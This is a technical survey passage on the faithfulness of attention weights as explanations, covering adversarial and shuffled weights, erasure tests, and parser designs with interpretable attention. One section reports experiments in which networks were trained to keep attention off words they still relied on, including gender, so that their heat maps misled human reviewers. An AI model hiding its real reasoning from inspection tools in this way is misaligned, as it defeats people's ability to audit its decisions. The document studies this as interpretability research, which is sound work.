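Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with gradients and deletion but rejected the conclusions drawn from replacing the weights. They thought it unsurprising that other weights could give the same prediction, since an average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the network reduces them to one number. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them, which was trained together with the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that any network would produce the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, with far more freedom than a network has.

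Whether this second objection applies depends on the claim being tested. An experimenter who wants to know whether one decision by a trained network relied on its attention weights has to change the weights in that network, and it doesn't matter whether another network would have produced the new ones. But testing whether training could have led to a different heat map and equally good predictions requires a whole network that behaves this way, which Wiegreffe and Pinter set out to build.

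Their adversary is a second network with its own attention component. Training rewards it for matching the first network's outputs and for moving its weights away from the first network's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Here a is the adversary, b is the original, KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and λ sets how much that distance counts. They also trained a network with equal weights throughout. Finally, they trained a simpler network that sees each word without its context, and they gave it fixed weights from various sources to see which were useful. The table shows F1 for recognizing the positive label:

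| Network | Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM | adversary's own (λ = 0.001) | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Without context | equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Without context | learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Without context | from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
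| Without context | from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Equal weights did nearly as well as learned weights on some tasks. On two news tasks that the table omits, equal weights scored less than a point lower. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those tasks from the later tests, arguing that attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it.

The adversary did well on three of the four tasks in the table, even with weights at an average JSD of 0.58 to 0.62 from the original's. On diabetes, it matched the original's score of 0.775 only when a smaller λ kept its weights closer, at a JSD of 0.41. That is still further apart than the reversed weights in the running example. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such adversaries exist but that the weights are harder to change than the earlier experiment suggested. They also retrained the ordinary network from eight random starting points.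 On sentences from film reviews, the weights stayed much the same. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that large adversarial differences seemed less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter rely most on the network without context. That network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and usually did poorly with the adversary's, so they infer that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. This is convincing evidence about which words carry useful information, but weaker evidence about what the LSTM used. On IMDb, the adversary scored 0.905 with its own weights, but the network without context scored only 0.700 with the same weights. This is probably because the adversary's LSTM moved information from the useful words to other positions, where a network without context cannot use it. Weights that work well in one network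 can therefore look useless in this test.

### Erasing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier standard. They asked whether the largest weights fall on the contextual vectors that matter most to the final layer, without asking which words those vectors represent. They set weights in trained classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. The texts were reviews and questions with five or ten possible labels.

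Serrano and Smith's main classifiers apply attention to words and then to sentences, and they tested the weights on sentences. Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, but it changed the chosen label in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the data set. They think repetition is part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify the question.

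They then erased weights from the largest down until the label changed, and compared this with erasing them in other orders. One order ranked the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and another by that gradient multiplied by the weight. In the three-word example with "tomatoes", "red" and "likes", the gradient corresponds to a word's push on the margin, and the product corresponds to its contribution. Erasing by attention weight removes "tomatoes" first, while the other two orders remove "red" first.

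The gradient order was usually more efficient. For every classifier with an encoder, the cases where it needed fewer erasures than attention outnumbered the cases where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In classifiers with a recurrent encoder and attention over hundreds of words, a surprisingly large share of the words had to be erased before the label changed. Fewer erasures were needed when the encoder could mix in only a word's close neighbours. Far fewer were needed without any encoder, and attention then generally did as well as gradients or better. Like Jain and Wallace's comparison, this suggests that much of the problem arises before attention, when the encoder spreads information across positions.

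Erasing an input can also strengthen a decision, as in the three-word example, where excluding "tomatoes" raised the margin from 0.39 to 1.07. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the largest weight and counted how often the model became more confident in its answer. By this measure, raw attention was among the worst of nine explanation methods in tests on nine data sets of text and images, and multiplying it by the gradient helped considerably.

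### Networks trained to hide the words they use

In all these experiments on single texts, the altered weights were ones that the network would never have displayed. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, instead trained networks whose own heat maps were misleading. They chose a set I of words for each task and added a penalty for attending to them:

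$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\right)$$

The penalty is zero if these words have no attention weight and grows without limit as their share of the total approaches 1. It doesn't stop the network from using the words in other ways.

The clearest case is a task designed so that pronouns determine the right answer. An LSTM classifier scored 100% and gave the pronouns 96.8% of its attention. Training with the penalty on attention to pronouns left the score at 100% but cut their share to less than a millionth of one per cent. Such a classifier reached only 63.3% without the pronouns, so the one trained with the penalty must still have been using them.

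When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, the classifier still got over 99% right, because the LSTM had already carried the information to other positions. A classifier without an LSTM fell to about 50%, because it had relied on the tiny weights that remained and had made the pronouns' vectors much longer to compensate. Hiding didn't always succeed, as in a sentiment task where the LSTM classifier lost 16 points of accuracy, although BERT lost almost nothing.

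They also showed three graduate students heat maps from classifiers that used gender to decide whether a biography described a physician or a surgeon. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention, and none when they saw the penalized attention. They still rated the words highlighted by the penalized attention 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary attention. Only three students took part, but their answers agreed almost perfectly.

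Pruthi and colleagues' other experiments come closer to parsing. They used networks with a bidirectional encoder, a decoder that keeps a state, and attention at every output step, much like the network Liu and Zhang adapted. Three tasks were artificial: swapping neighbouring symbols, copying a sequence and reversing it. Here, the experimenters knew exactly which input each output required, and they penalized attention to it. The fourth task was translation from English to German. The first number in each cell is accuracy, or for translation a standard quality score called BLEU, and the second is the percentage of attention on the required input:

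| Task | Ordinary attention | Penalized attention (λ = 1) | Equal weights | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 100.0 / 94.5 | 99.8 / 0.03 | 97.8 / 5.2 | 96.4 / 0 |
| Copying | 99.9 / 98.8 | 92.9 / 0.02 | 93.8 / 5.2 | 84.1 / 0 |
| Reversing | 100.0 / 94.1 | 99.8 / 0.01 | 88.1 / 4.7 | 84.1 / 0 |
| Translation | 24.4 / 20.6 | 20.6 / 1.1 | 18.5 / 5.9 | 14.9 / 0 |

In the artificial tasks, ordinary training produced attention that closely matched the required inputs. But a network could also reverse sequences almost perfectly with practically no attention on the symbol it was about to write. Some of these networks attended one or two positions away, where the encoder had stored the information. Others put all their attention on the first position. Two networks trained with the same penalty could differ in where they attended merely because they started from different random numbers.

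A parser with the first of these habits might have its darkest cell on "likes" while relying on "red" to choose LEFT-ARC(amod). Pruthi and colleagues' experiments therefore show that a pale cell doesn't prove the network ignored the word. They don't show that ordinary heat maps are misleading, because nobody would train a parser to keep its attention off the words it uses. But attention can be off by one word even without a training penalty, as Serrano and Smith note from earlier work on translation.

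### Cases where the weights matter more

Tutek and Šnajder investigated why changing a classifier's attention weights affects its predictions so little. They gave all the attention to one contextual vector at a time and found that most vectors in an ordinary classifier led to nearly the same prediction as the complete text. The LSTM had copied the information needed for the prediction to almost every position, so it hardly mattered where the weights were.

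Tutek and Šnajder then added a penalty that kept each contextual vector close to the vector of its own word. For IMDb reviews, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 43.3 points with this penalty and by 13.4 without it, so the penalty made the weights much harder to replace. It lowered the unshuffled classifier's F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1. They acknowledge that this does not by itself make a large weight a faithful measure of the word's importance.

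The effect of replacing the weights also depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) trained and tested networks with equal weights and found that performance on classifying single texts fell by an average of 0.1%. It fell by 49.5% on tasks with a pair of texts and by 51.2% on tasks that generate a sequence. Parsing by actions generates a sequence, so the results for classifiers may be a poor guide to it.

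*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* maintains that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, and that the part of attention that affects the output provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting it in tasks that require context. That second claim covers only the part that affects the output, so it doesn't justify heat maps of the raw weights.

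Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, found that attention can be faithful in one condition and not in another, even within the same model. The model detects two kinds of fake speech, synthetic speech and replayed recordings. Six groups of hand-designed acoustic features attend to 13 layers of a speech encoder, so the weights belong to layers, not words. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention and measured how much the error rate rose. For replayed speech, layers with larger weights tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of a relation.

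A second intervention, which removed everything that the hand-designed features contributed through attention, suggests why. It raised the error rate for replayed speech from 2.00% to 2.76%, but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. Attention tracked importance only where its output was useful. The average map was also stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between maps from different samples of the data, so its stability did not show that it was faithful. The correlations between attention and importance are tentative because they come from only 13 layers of one trained model, but they are a good reason to test a parser's attention separately for different kinds of decision.

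### The parser that averaged its words

Two years before the dispute began, Liu and Zhang came close to running Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test on a parser. Their averaging version, which differed only in its weights, scored 91.9% UAS, compared with 92.4% for the full parser. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, such a small loss would raise doubts about whether this parser needs attention. The version that scored 88.5% doesn't remove these doubts, because it also has learned attention and differs in lacking the division into stack and buffer.

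Separate averages give a parser more information than equal weights give a classifier, because the boundary between the segments moves. Let A<sub>t</sub> be the average of the first t contextual vectors. Then

$$t A_t - (t-1) A_{t-1} = h_t$$

so a decoder that retained the previous average and the number of words could work out the vector of the word it had just shifted. In the running example, the buffer average changes at step 5 from the mean of "tomatoes" and the full stop to the full stop alone, and the difference identifies "tomatoes". Nobody has shown that the parser does this. But it could explain why equal weights cost Liu and Zhang's parser so little and cost networks that generate other kinds of sequence so much. An equal-weight average over a whole sentence is the same at every step.

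The averaging version also had the whole of its training to adapt to equal weights, and results for classifiers indicate how much that can matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with equal weights, while Tutek and Šnajder made the weights equal only after training, in networks of nearly the same design. These are the losses in points of F1:

| Data set | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights only after training |
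|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| SST | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| IMDb | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Anemia | 3.9 | 21.6 |

The loss after training was between three and twelve times as large. Part of this loss may come from giving the final layer unfamiliar input. Still, the 20 Newsgroups figures cast doubt on the rule that attention can't explain a model if the task doesn't need it. A network can learn to rely on attention even if another could do the task without it. Liu and Zhang's parser might likewise lose far more than half a point if someone averaged its vectors after training.

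Two accuracy scores also can't show what happened at a particular step. Out of 1,000 words, the version with learned weights attaches 76 to the wrong syntactic head, and the averaging version attaches 81. The two could differ in correctness on as few as 5 words, if the averaging version makes all of the other's errors, or as many as 157, if they have no errors in common. Even if both versions produced the same tree, they might have chosen LEFT-ARC(amod) because of different words.

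Another version in the same experiment built vectors for partial trees and applied stack attention only to words still on the stack, so it could not give "Tom" any weight after step 3. It also scored 92.4%, so two parsers can be equally accurate even though one produces heat maps that the other cannot.

### What could be different about parsing

No published study appears to have shuffled the attention weights of a trained transition-based parser or searched for adversarial ones. Kitaev and Klein ran a related test by switching off parts of a trained parser's attention, but their parser has no stack or buffer, and they measured overall accuracy rather than single decisions.

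The closest work on semantic parsers, which translate questions into a formal language, concerns database queries. *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries* (2020) found that attention without special training concentrated on a few items, usually not the ones that human annotators had matched. That comparison tests plausibility, whereas *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models* (2024) intervened on the model. It corrupted attention to the question's text in both the encoder and the decoder to demonstrate what it calls duplicative robustness. The term suggests that the text can reach the output by either route, so blocking only one would understate the text's importance. The study could also predict from the attention weights whether a database column belonged in the query, which shows that the weights contain this information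 but not that the model reads it from them.

Some features of parsing should make the weights harder to replace than in a classifier. The encoder of Liu and Zhang's parser runs once, before the first action, and the parser uses the resulting vectors for every decision. The running example requires nine decisions, so the encoder can't just copy one answer to every position, as Tutek and Šnajder's classifiers did. The parser also chooses among many actions, since each arc can have many labels, and a choice among many options restricts the weights more than a choice between two. Evidence is also less repetitive in parsing. A review may criticize a film in several sentences, but only "red" can be the adjective in an amod arc between "red" and "tomatoes".

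The explicit state has the opposite effect. Arc-standard rules require two words on the stack before an arc is possible, so the first two actions must be SHIFT whatever the weights are. If the parser rules out impossible actions, including these steps in an experiment would make attention look less important than it is. Some weights also cannot change. Just before step 6, the four stack weights can be arranged in 24 ways, but the full stop is alone in the buffer segment, so its weight stays at 1. The decoder state also retains some information from earlier weighted sums, so new weights at step 6 may have no effect because the parser already received the information at step 5.

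Changing the weights at every step would deal with these traces but create another problem, because each action depends on the earlier ones. A sentence of 20 tokens takes 39 actions. If new weights had a 2% chance of changing each action, independently of the others, the whole sequence would stay the same only 45% of the time. After the first change, the parser would also have a different stack and buffer, so its later choices would no longer be directly comparable with the original ones. An experimenter can avoid this by forcing the parser through its original actions and recording how far the new weights shift the action probabilities at each step.

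## Parsers designed so that attention can be read

Researchers who replace attention weights take a trained network and try to find out what its weights mean. A designer can instead build a parser whose weights have a fixed meaning from the start. The conclusions readers can draw from those weights depend on what the design guarantees, which is usually less than they might infer from a heat map.

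### Attention as the parser's output

In the graph-based parser of Dozat and Manning, attention chooses arcs instead of mixing vectors. A bidirectional LSTM produces a contextual vector for each word, and two small networks reduce it to shorter vectors, d<sub>i</sub> for word i as a dependent and g<sub>i</sub> for word i as a syntactic head. The biaffine score for word j as the syntactic head of word i is

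$$s_{ij} = g_j^{\top} U d_i + g_j^{\top} u$$

Training sets the matrix U and the vector u. The first term measures how well the two words go together, and the second measures how likely word j is to have any dependents. A softmax over the candidate heads for word i turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose that for "red" the first term is 3 for "tomatoes" and 0 for "likes", and the second term is 1 for "tomatoes" and 2 for "likes". The totals are 4 and 2, so "tomatoes" gets about 7.4 times the weight of "likes". The separate terms also show that "likes" is more likely to be a syntactic head in general, but gets less weight here because it is a poor match for "red".

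A weight of 0.97 in this parser means that the model gives the arc a probability of 0.97. But a word's largest weight does not always become an arc, because the trained parser runs an algorithm that finds the best complete tree. Suppose "likes" gives a weight of 0.50 to "tomatoes" and 0.45 to the artificial root, while "tomatoes" gives 0.90 to "likes" and 0.05 to the root. Taking the largest weight for each word would make the two words each other's syntactic heads, which is not a tree. The best tree attaches "likes" to the root, even though "likes" gives a larger weight to "tomatoes".

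The weight also applies only to the arc. *Scaling Graph-Based Dependency Parsing with Arc Vectorization and Attention-Based Refinement*, a 2025 paper on a successor to this parser, describes labelling as a separate task with its own biaffine function, which most systems apply once they have a tree. The weight from "red" to "tomatoes" therefore does not show why the parser chose the label amod.

The size of an attention weight depends partly on how the scores are scaled. Transformers divide attention scores by the square root of the vectors' dimension before the softmax, but the biaffine parser does not. Gajo, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dependency Parsing is More Parameter-Efficient with Normalization* that without this step, the weights become sharp and parsers need extra parameters to compensate. Rescaling the scores would change the weights but not their order, so a weight of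 0.99 is better evidence of which syntactic head the model scores highest than of how likely that head is to be correct.

None of this shows which words led to the arc. Dozat and Manning point out that each word's vector has to carry enough information to identify the word's syntactic head and all its dependents, rule out other words, and pass relevant information to the vectors of neighbouring words. "Likes" could therefore affect the score between "red" and "tomatoes" through either word's vector. Testing this would require applying gradients or erasure to the weight itself, as for any other output.

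Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing*, made a different part of the decision readable. Their parser compares each possible arc with arcs in the training data, so it might link "red" to "tomatoes" because the pair resembles "green" and "apples". A reader can see how much each training arc contributed, but not what made the arcs similar.

### Pointing at the next word

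Attention can be the output of a transition-based parser too. *Stack-Pointer Networks for Dependency Parsing* (Ma, Hu et al., 2018) describes a parser that builds the tree from the root downwards. Its stack holds words that may still need dependents. At each step, the parser computes a biaffine score between its decoder state and every word, and the softmax of these scores gives the probability of choosing each word as the next dependent of the word on top of the stack. If the parser chooses a different word, it adds that word to the stack. If it chooses the top word itself, that word has no more dependents, and the parser removes it.

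For "Tom likes red tomatoes." the correct steps are:

| Step | Top of the stack | Word it points to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | likes | new arc |
| 2 | likes | Tom | new arc |
| 3 | Tom | Tom | "Tom" removed |
| 4 | likes | tomatoes | new arc |
| 5 | tomatoes | red | new arc |
| 6 | red | red | "red" removed |
| 7 | tomatoes | tomatoes | "tomatoes" removed |
| 8 | likes | . | new arc |
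| 9 | . | . | full stop removed |
| 10 | likes | likes | "likes" removed |

A reader has to know this code to interpret the heat map. The dark cell on "Tom" at step 3 means that the parser has finished with the word, not that "Tom" was important evidence.

As in the biaffine parser, the parser does not always choose the word with the largest weight. It can choose dependents only from a list of words that still lack a syntactic head. With beam search, it may also choose a sequence that includes a less probable step.

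The evidence for a choice can come from words outside the arc. At each step the decoder receives the sum of up to three contextual vectors:

$$\beta_t = h_{top} + h_{grandparent} + h_{sibling}$$

The three vectors belong to the top word, its syntactic head (the grandparent), and the dependent it received last (the sibling). At step 5 the top word is "tomatoes" and its head is "likes", and there is no sibling yet. The decoder is an LSTM, so it also retains information from steps 1 to 4. The version with all three vectors was the most accurate for English and Chinese, and the version without the grandparent was slightly better for German. These comparisons are between separately trained parsers, but they suggest that the extra words are useful. A weight of 0.98 on "red" at step 5 doesn't show whether "likes" helped to produce that weight.

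### Attention restricted to the stack and the buffer

Other designs keep attention as a way of mixing vectors but control which vectors it can mix. Zhang and colleagues give each word two markers. The marker r<sub>i</sub> becomes 1 when the parser removes word i from the stack, and s<sub>i</sub> becomes 1 when the parser puts the word onto it. The weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{(1 - r_i)\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k (1 - r_k)\exp(e_k)}, \qquad e_i = v^{\top}\tanh(W z + U h_i + S s_i)$$

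where z is the previous decoder state and training sets v, W, U and S. In the running example just before step 6, only "Tom" has r = 1, so its weight is exactly zero. "Likes", "red" and "tomatoes" have s = 1, which adds a learned vector to the calculation of their scores. The full stop has neither marker.

The marker r guarantees that the contextual vector of a removed word contributes nothing to the sum. The marker s lets the network distinguish stack words from buffer words, but the network can still put all its weight on the buffer.

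| Version | UAS on the English test set |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 91.84 |
| Both markers, one layer of attention | 92.70 |
| Both markers, three layers | 93.71 |
| Three layers, without s | 93.02 |
| Three layers, without r | 93.27 |

The markers account for 0.86 points of the improvement and the extra layers for 1.01, which is more than half. But the extra layers also make the heat map harder to read. Each layer's weighted sum helps set the next layer's weights, and the decoder receives all three sums, so a word can be dark in one layer and pale in another.

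Zhang and colleagues also rule out impossible actions, so in the running example their parser must choose SHIFT at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 regardless of its attention weights.

*Transition-based Parsing with Stack-Transformers* separates the stack from the buffer completely, with one masked attention head for each. For the stack head, the score of word i at step t is

$$e_{ti} = \frac{(W_Q b_t)^{\top}(W_K h_i)}{\sqrt{d}} + m_{ti}$$

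Here b<sub>t</sub> encodes the actions so far, d is the size of the vectors being compared, and the mask m<sub>ti</sub> is 0 if word i is on the stack and minus infinity if it is not. The parser updates both heads' masks after every action. In this table, S marks a word that the stack head can read, B one that the buffer head can read, and a dash one that neither can:

| Action just taken | Tom | likes | red | tomatoes | . |
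|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | B | B | B | B | B |
| SHIFT | S | B | B | B | B |
| SHIFT | S | S | B | B | B |
| LEFT-ARC(nsubj) | – | S | B | B | B |
| SHIFT | – | S | S | B | B |
| SHIFT | – | S | S | S | B |
| LEFT-ARC(amod) | – | S | – | S | B |

The mask determines which words a head can attend to, but the weights among those words are as hard to interpret as any other attention weights. The vectors for the permitted words also contain information about surrounding words, so after the last action in the table, the stack head can still receive information about "red" from the vector for "tomatoes".

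*Transition-based Parsing with Stack-Transformers* counts the two free heads in each layer as a fundamental advantage over Zhang and colleagues' design. That may be true for accuracy, but someone interpreting the stack head's weights also has to account for the free heads.

The masks improved accuracy considerably. On the test set, UAS rose from 94.4 to 96.2 and LAS from 92.6 to 94.7. The development scores, averaged over three training runs, give more detail:

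| Version | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Ordinary Transformer, with common words named in SHIFT | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| One stack head and one buffer head | 95.7 | 94.1 |
| Buffer head only | 95.8 | 94.0 |
| Stack head only | 95.5 | 93.8 |
| Stack head limited to the top two words | 95.4 | 93.8 |

The version in the second row has no masks, but when a SHIFT moves one of the 100 most frequent words, the action includes the word itself. The action history therefore contains more information about what is on the stack. This change alone brought 1.3 of the 1.8 points of UAS. The parser can evidently get much of the same information from its action history, and the masked versions can also use that history, since b<sub>t</sub> encodes it.

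The version without a stack head did as well as the one with both. The paper suggests that a third free attention head may help more than a stack head when the parser has no composed vectors for partial trees. Whatever the reason, a picture of the stack head would show a component that a parser doesn't need to reach the same accuracy. Retraining without the stack head cannot show whether a parser trained with it relies on it.

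### When one word stands for a phrase

Fernández-González and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021) use these masks in a parser for discontinuous phrases, which are interrupted by other words. In "What does Tom like?", for example, "what" belongs with "like", but "does Tom" comes between them. Nearly 20% of the sentences in the standard English treebank contain such phrases. The parser handles them with SWAP, an action that moves the second word on the stack back to the buffer.

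The masks change with the parser's actions. SHIFT moves a word from the buffer mask to the stack mask, and SWAP moves one back. Opening a phrase leaves the masks unchanged, because attention can only cover words and a phrase label is not a word. REDUCE hides every word of the finished phrase except the first, which represents the whole phrase from then on.

This makes the labels on a heat map misleading. After the parser closes the noun phrase "red tomatoes", "red" stays visible and "tomatoes" does not. A dark cell on "red" may then mean that the parser is using the noun phrase, so it isn't evidence that the adjective itself matters. Although "red" now stands for the whole phrase, its vector is still the encoder's contextual vector for that word. The parser of Kuncoro and colleagues instead computes a new vector for each finished phrase.

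The parser is accurate, with an F1 of 95.84 on the standard English test set using its best way of writing trees as actions. That score reflects the whole network, including word vectors from a large pretrained model, so it does not show how much the masked heads contributed.

Some language models that generate a tree along with the sentence combine masks with new vectors. In *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024), an arc action triggers a step called COMPOSE, which attends only to the two words being joined. The model then hides both words from all later steps and replaces the syntactic head with the new vector. At other steps, STACK attention is limited to what remains on the stack. These models work strictly from left to right, so no earlier vector can contain information about a later word. Once "Tom" has joined "likes", later steps can access "Tom" only through the composed vector.

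This guarantee is much stronger than the Stack-Transformer's because it prevents information from bypassing attention as well as limiting attention itself. But it applies to the composed vector as a whole, so a large weight on that vector does not show which part of its content the model uses, as is also true of Kuncoro and colleagues' parser.

*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) investigates whether weights restricted in this way can model how people retrieve earlier material from memory. A good match with human behaviour would make the weights useful to psychologists, but it would not be evidence that the model's next prediction depended on the items with the largest weights.

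Hiding words also has a cost. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares sixteen such models, and later researchers cite it for the finding that models do better if the words of a finished phrase stay visible. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, confirmed most of this with larger models. These are their results for three models with about 500 million parameters, trained on the same sequences of words and brackets:

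| Attention | BLiMP (higher is better) | Summaries (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished phrases hidden | 83.32 | 20.67 | 15.47 |
| Finished phrases visible, COMPOSE kept | 83.21 | 22.14 | 14.00 |
| No special masks | 83.72 | 23.59 | 13.95 |

The strictest masks gave the worst summaries and the highest perplexity, and they had no advantage on BLiMP's grammatical minimal pairs. At 100 million parameters, they had still outscored the unmasked model on BLiMP, 83.28 to 81.46. The design whose attention reveals the most about where information can flow is therefore the least attractive of the three for most purposes.

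Wang and colleagues suggest that the unmasked model may learn to summarize a phrase at its closing bracket. If so, its attention might resemble COMPOSE without a mask to enforce it. They did not test this, which they note would require intervening on the model's internal vectors or its attention.

### Attention heads tied to labels

Mrini and colleagues wanted each attention head to represent a type of phrase. Their graph-based parser passes vectors from a large pretrained model through three ordinary self-attention layers and then a Label Attention Layer. This last layer has 112 heads, as many as there are phrase categories in their English data, but nothing forces a head to specialize in one category.

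An ordinary attention head computes a separate query for each word. A label head has one query vector q, which is fixed after training, and so produces a single list of weights for the whole sentence:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t\left(\frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here k<sub>t</sub> and v<sub>t</sub> are the key and value vectors of word t. The layer adds c to the vector of every word, shortens the results with a matrix and normalizes them. Each word then has 112 short vectors, one from each head, which the layer joins end to end. Because each head's output always occupies the same positions, a researcher can tell which part of the final vector came from head 35.

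A Transformer layer normally ends with a feed-forward network, which would mix these places together. Removing it keeps the heads' contributions traceable, and in one comparison it barely reduced accuracy: F1 went from 96.34 to 96.33, and LAS from 96.29 to 96.11. Those parsers used residual dropout, a training technique that randomly blanks out parts of a layer's output. Without residual dropout, removing the feed-forward network lowered F1 from 96.38 to 96.17. Mrini and colleagues report the 96.38 as their main English result, but that parser kept the feed-forward network, so their analysis of contributions describes a slightly different and less accurate parser.

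To trace contributions, they took the vector that represents each phrase and averaged the normalized values in each head's places. These heads were most often the largest contributors:

| Predicted category | Top attention heads, with share of phrases |
|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 35 (44.9%), 47 (13.0%), 0 (7.3%) |
| Verb phrase | 31 (61.1%), 111 (13.2%), 71 (7.5%) |
| Sentence or clause | 52 (48.6%), 31 (22.8%), 35 (6.9%), 111 (5.2%) |
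| Prepositional phrase | 35 (29.6%), 31 (26.7%), 111 (10.3%), 47 (9.4%) |

The heads clearly distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases. Sentences share top heads with both, and Mrini and colleagues conclude from this that the layer learned the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The overlap shows that the vectors of these phrases have something in common, but it is not evidence that the parser applies a rule.

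Their error analysis gives a reason to doubt that the top head explains the label. The two "noun phrase" heads, 35 and 47, were at least as likely to make the largest contribution when the parser rejected that label as when it chose it. The parser failed to label 53 noun phrases in the test set as noun phrases, and one of these two heads still contributed most in 36 of them (68%). Among the phrases that the parser did label as noun phrases, the figure was 58%.

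One likely reason is that the tracing stops before the parser chooses a tree. A network with a non-linear function turns the phrase's vector into a score for each category, and a search then picks the best tree. The places where head 35 has large values may have little effect on these scores, or may lower the score for a noun phrase.

The tracing also leaves out everything below the label layer. The three self-attention layers and the pretrained model have already mixed information from different words, so even a label head that puts all its weight on "tomatoes" could be passing on information about "red".

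The step from a head's contribution to the words it attends to is weaker still, because of how the parser represents phrases. It subtracts vectors at the edges of the phrase. For a phrase from word i to word j, the first half of the phrase's vector is the difference between the vectors of word j and word i − 1. The label head has added the same c to both. Before normalization, with P for the shortening matrix and x for the vectors that enter the layer, the difference is

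$$P(x_j + c) - P(x_{i-1} + c) = P(x_j - x_{i-1})$$

The weighted sum c cancels out in both halves of the phrase's vector, because each half is a difference. It can affect the phrase's vector only through the normalization, which can scale the two words differently. Head 35 could therefore be the top contributor to "red tomatoes" mainly because of how its matrix P treats the words at the edges, wherever its attention weights are.

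This matters for the one error that Mrini and colleagues trace back to words. The parser labelled "Fed Ready to Inject Big Funds" as a noun phrase instead of a sentence. Of the nine top heads, four focused on "Funds" and two on "Inject", which Mrini and colleagues say caused the wrong label. They suggest that forcing attention onto a relevant word might correct such errors. Moving the weight to "Inject" in the trained parser would be a good test of their explanation. The cancellation is a reason to expect a small effect.

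### A design tested by changing its weights

Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, changed the weights of an attention head built to be readable. Their network finds who did what to whom in a sentence, and one of its attention heads is a biaffine parser. That head's weights are the probabilities of the arcs, and the network also uses them to mix the vectors it passes to later layers, which assign the roles. Strubell and colleagues could therefore replace the weights with a different parse without changing the rest of the trained network.

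| Weights in the parsing head | F1 for roles, development set |
|---|---|
| The network's own | 82.24 |
| From Dozat and Manning's parser | 83.58 |
| From the annotated tree | 86.81 |

The later layers use these weights, since nothing else differed between the rows. They learned to rely on this head because Strubell and colleagues always gave them the annotated tree's weights during training. This also reduces the usual worry about unfamiliar input, because the annotated weights are the kind these layers received in training.

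The effect depended on whether the replacement parse was better than the network's own. In the 12% of sentences where only Dozat and Manning's parser was completely right, using its weights raised F1 from 74.33 to 76.96. In the 4% where only the network's own parse was right, the same replacement lowered F1 from 79.69 to 77.73. But in that second group, weights from the annotated tree raised F1 to 81.41, although the network already had the right tree. Because the annotated weights are all 0 or 1, part of the effect may come from how concentrated the weights are and not from which words receive them.

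A network trained without the parsing head scored 82.39, slightly higher than the full network with its own weights. The full network's later layers relied on the head, even though a network trained without it could do the task equally well.

The experiment supports the claim that the roles depend on the arcs in the parsing head, but it does not explain the arcs themselves. *GiLT* (2026) describes a similar language model, in which a biaffine scorer predicts arcs for each new word and the resulting graph feeds back into the model's hidden states. Swapping the graph in the same way could show how much the model's next-word predictions depend on it.

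*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) offers a way to test written explanations of attention heads that only mix vectors, which a heat map cannot do. It finds a short program that reproduces a head's attention pattern, replaces the head with the program and measures how well the language model still works. Replacing heads with their best programs did less damage than removing them. In a Stack-Transformer, the program might put all the stack head's weight on the top two words. The explanation would pass the test if the trained parser still chose the same actions with nearly the same probabilities, but did not when the program chose two other stack words.
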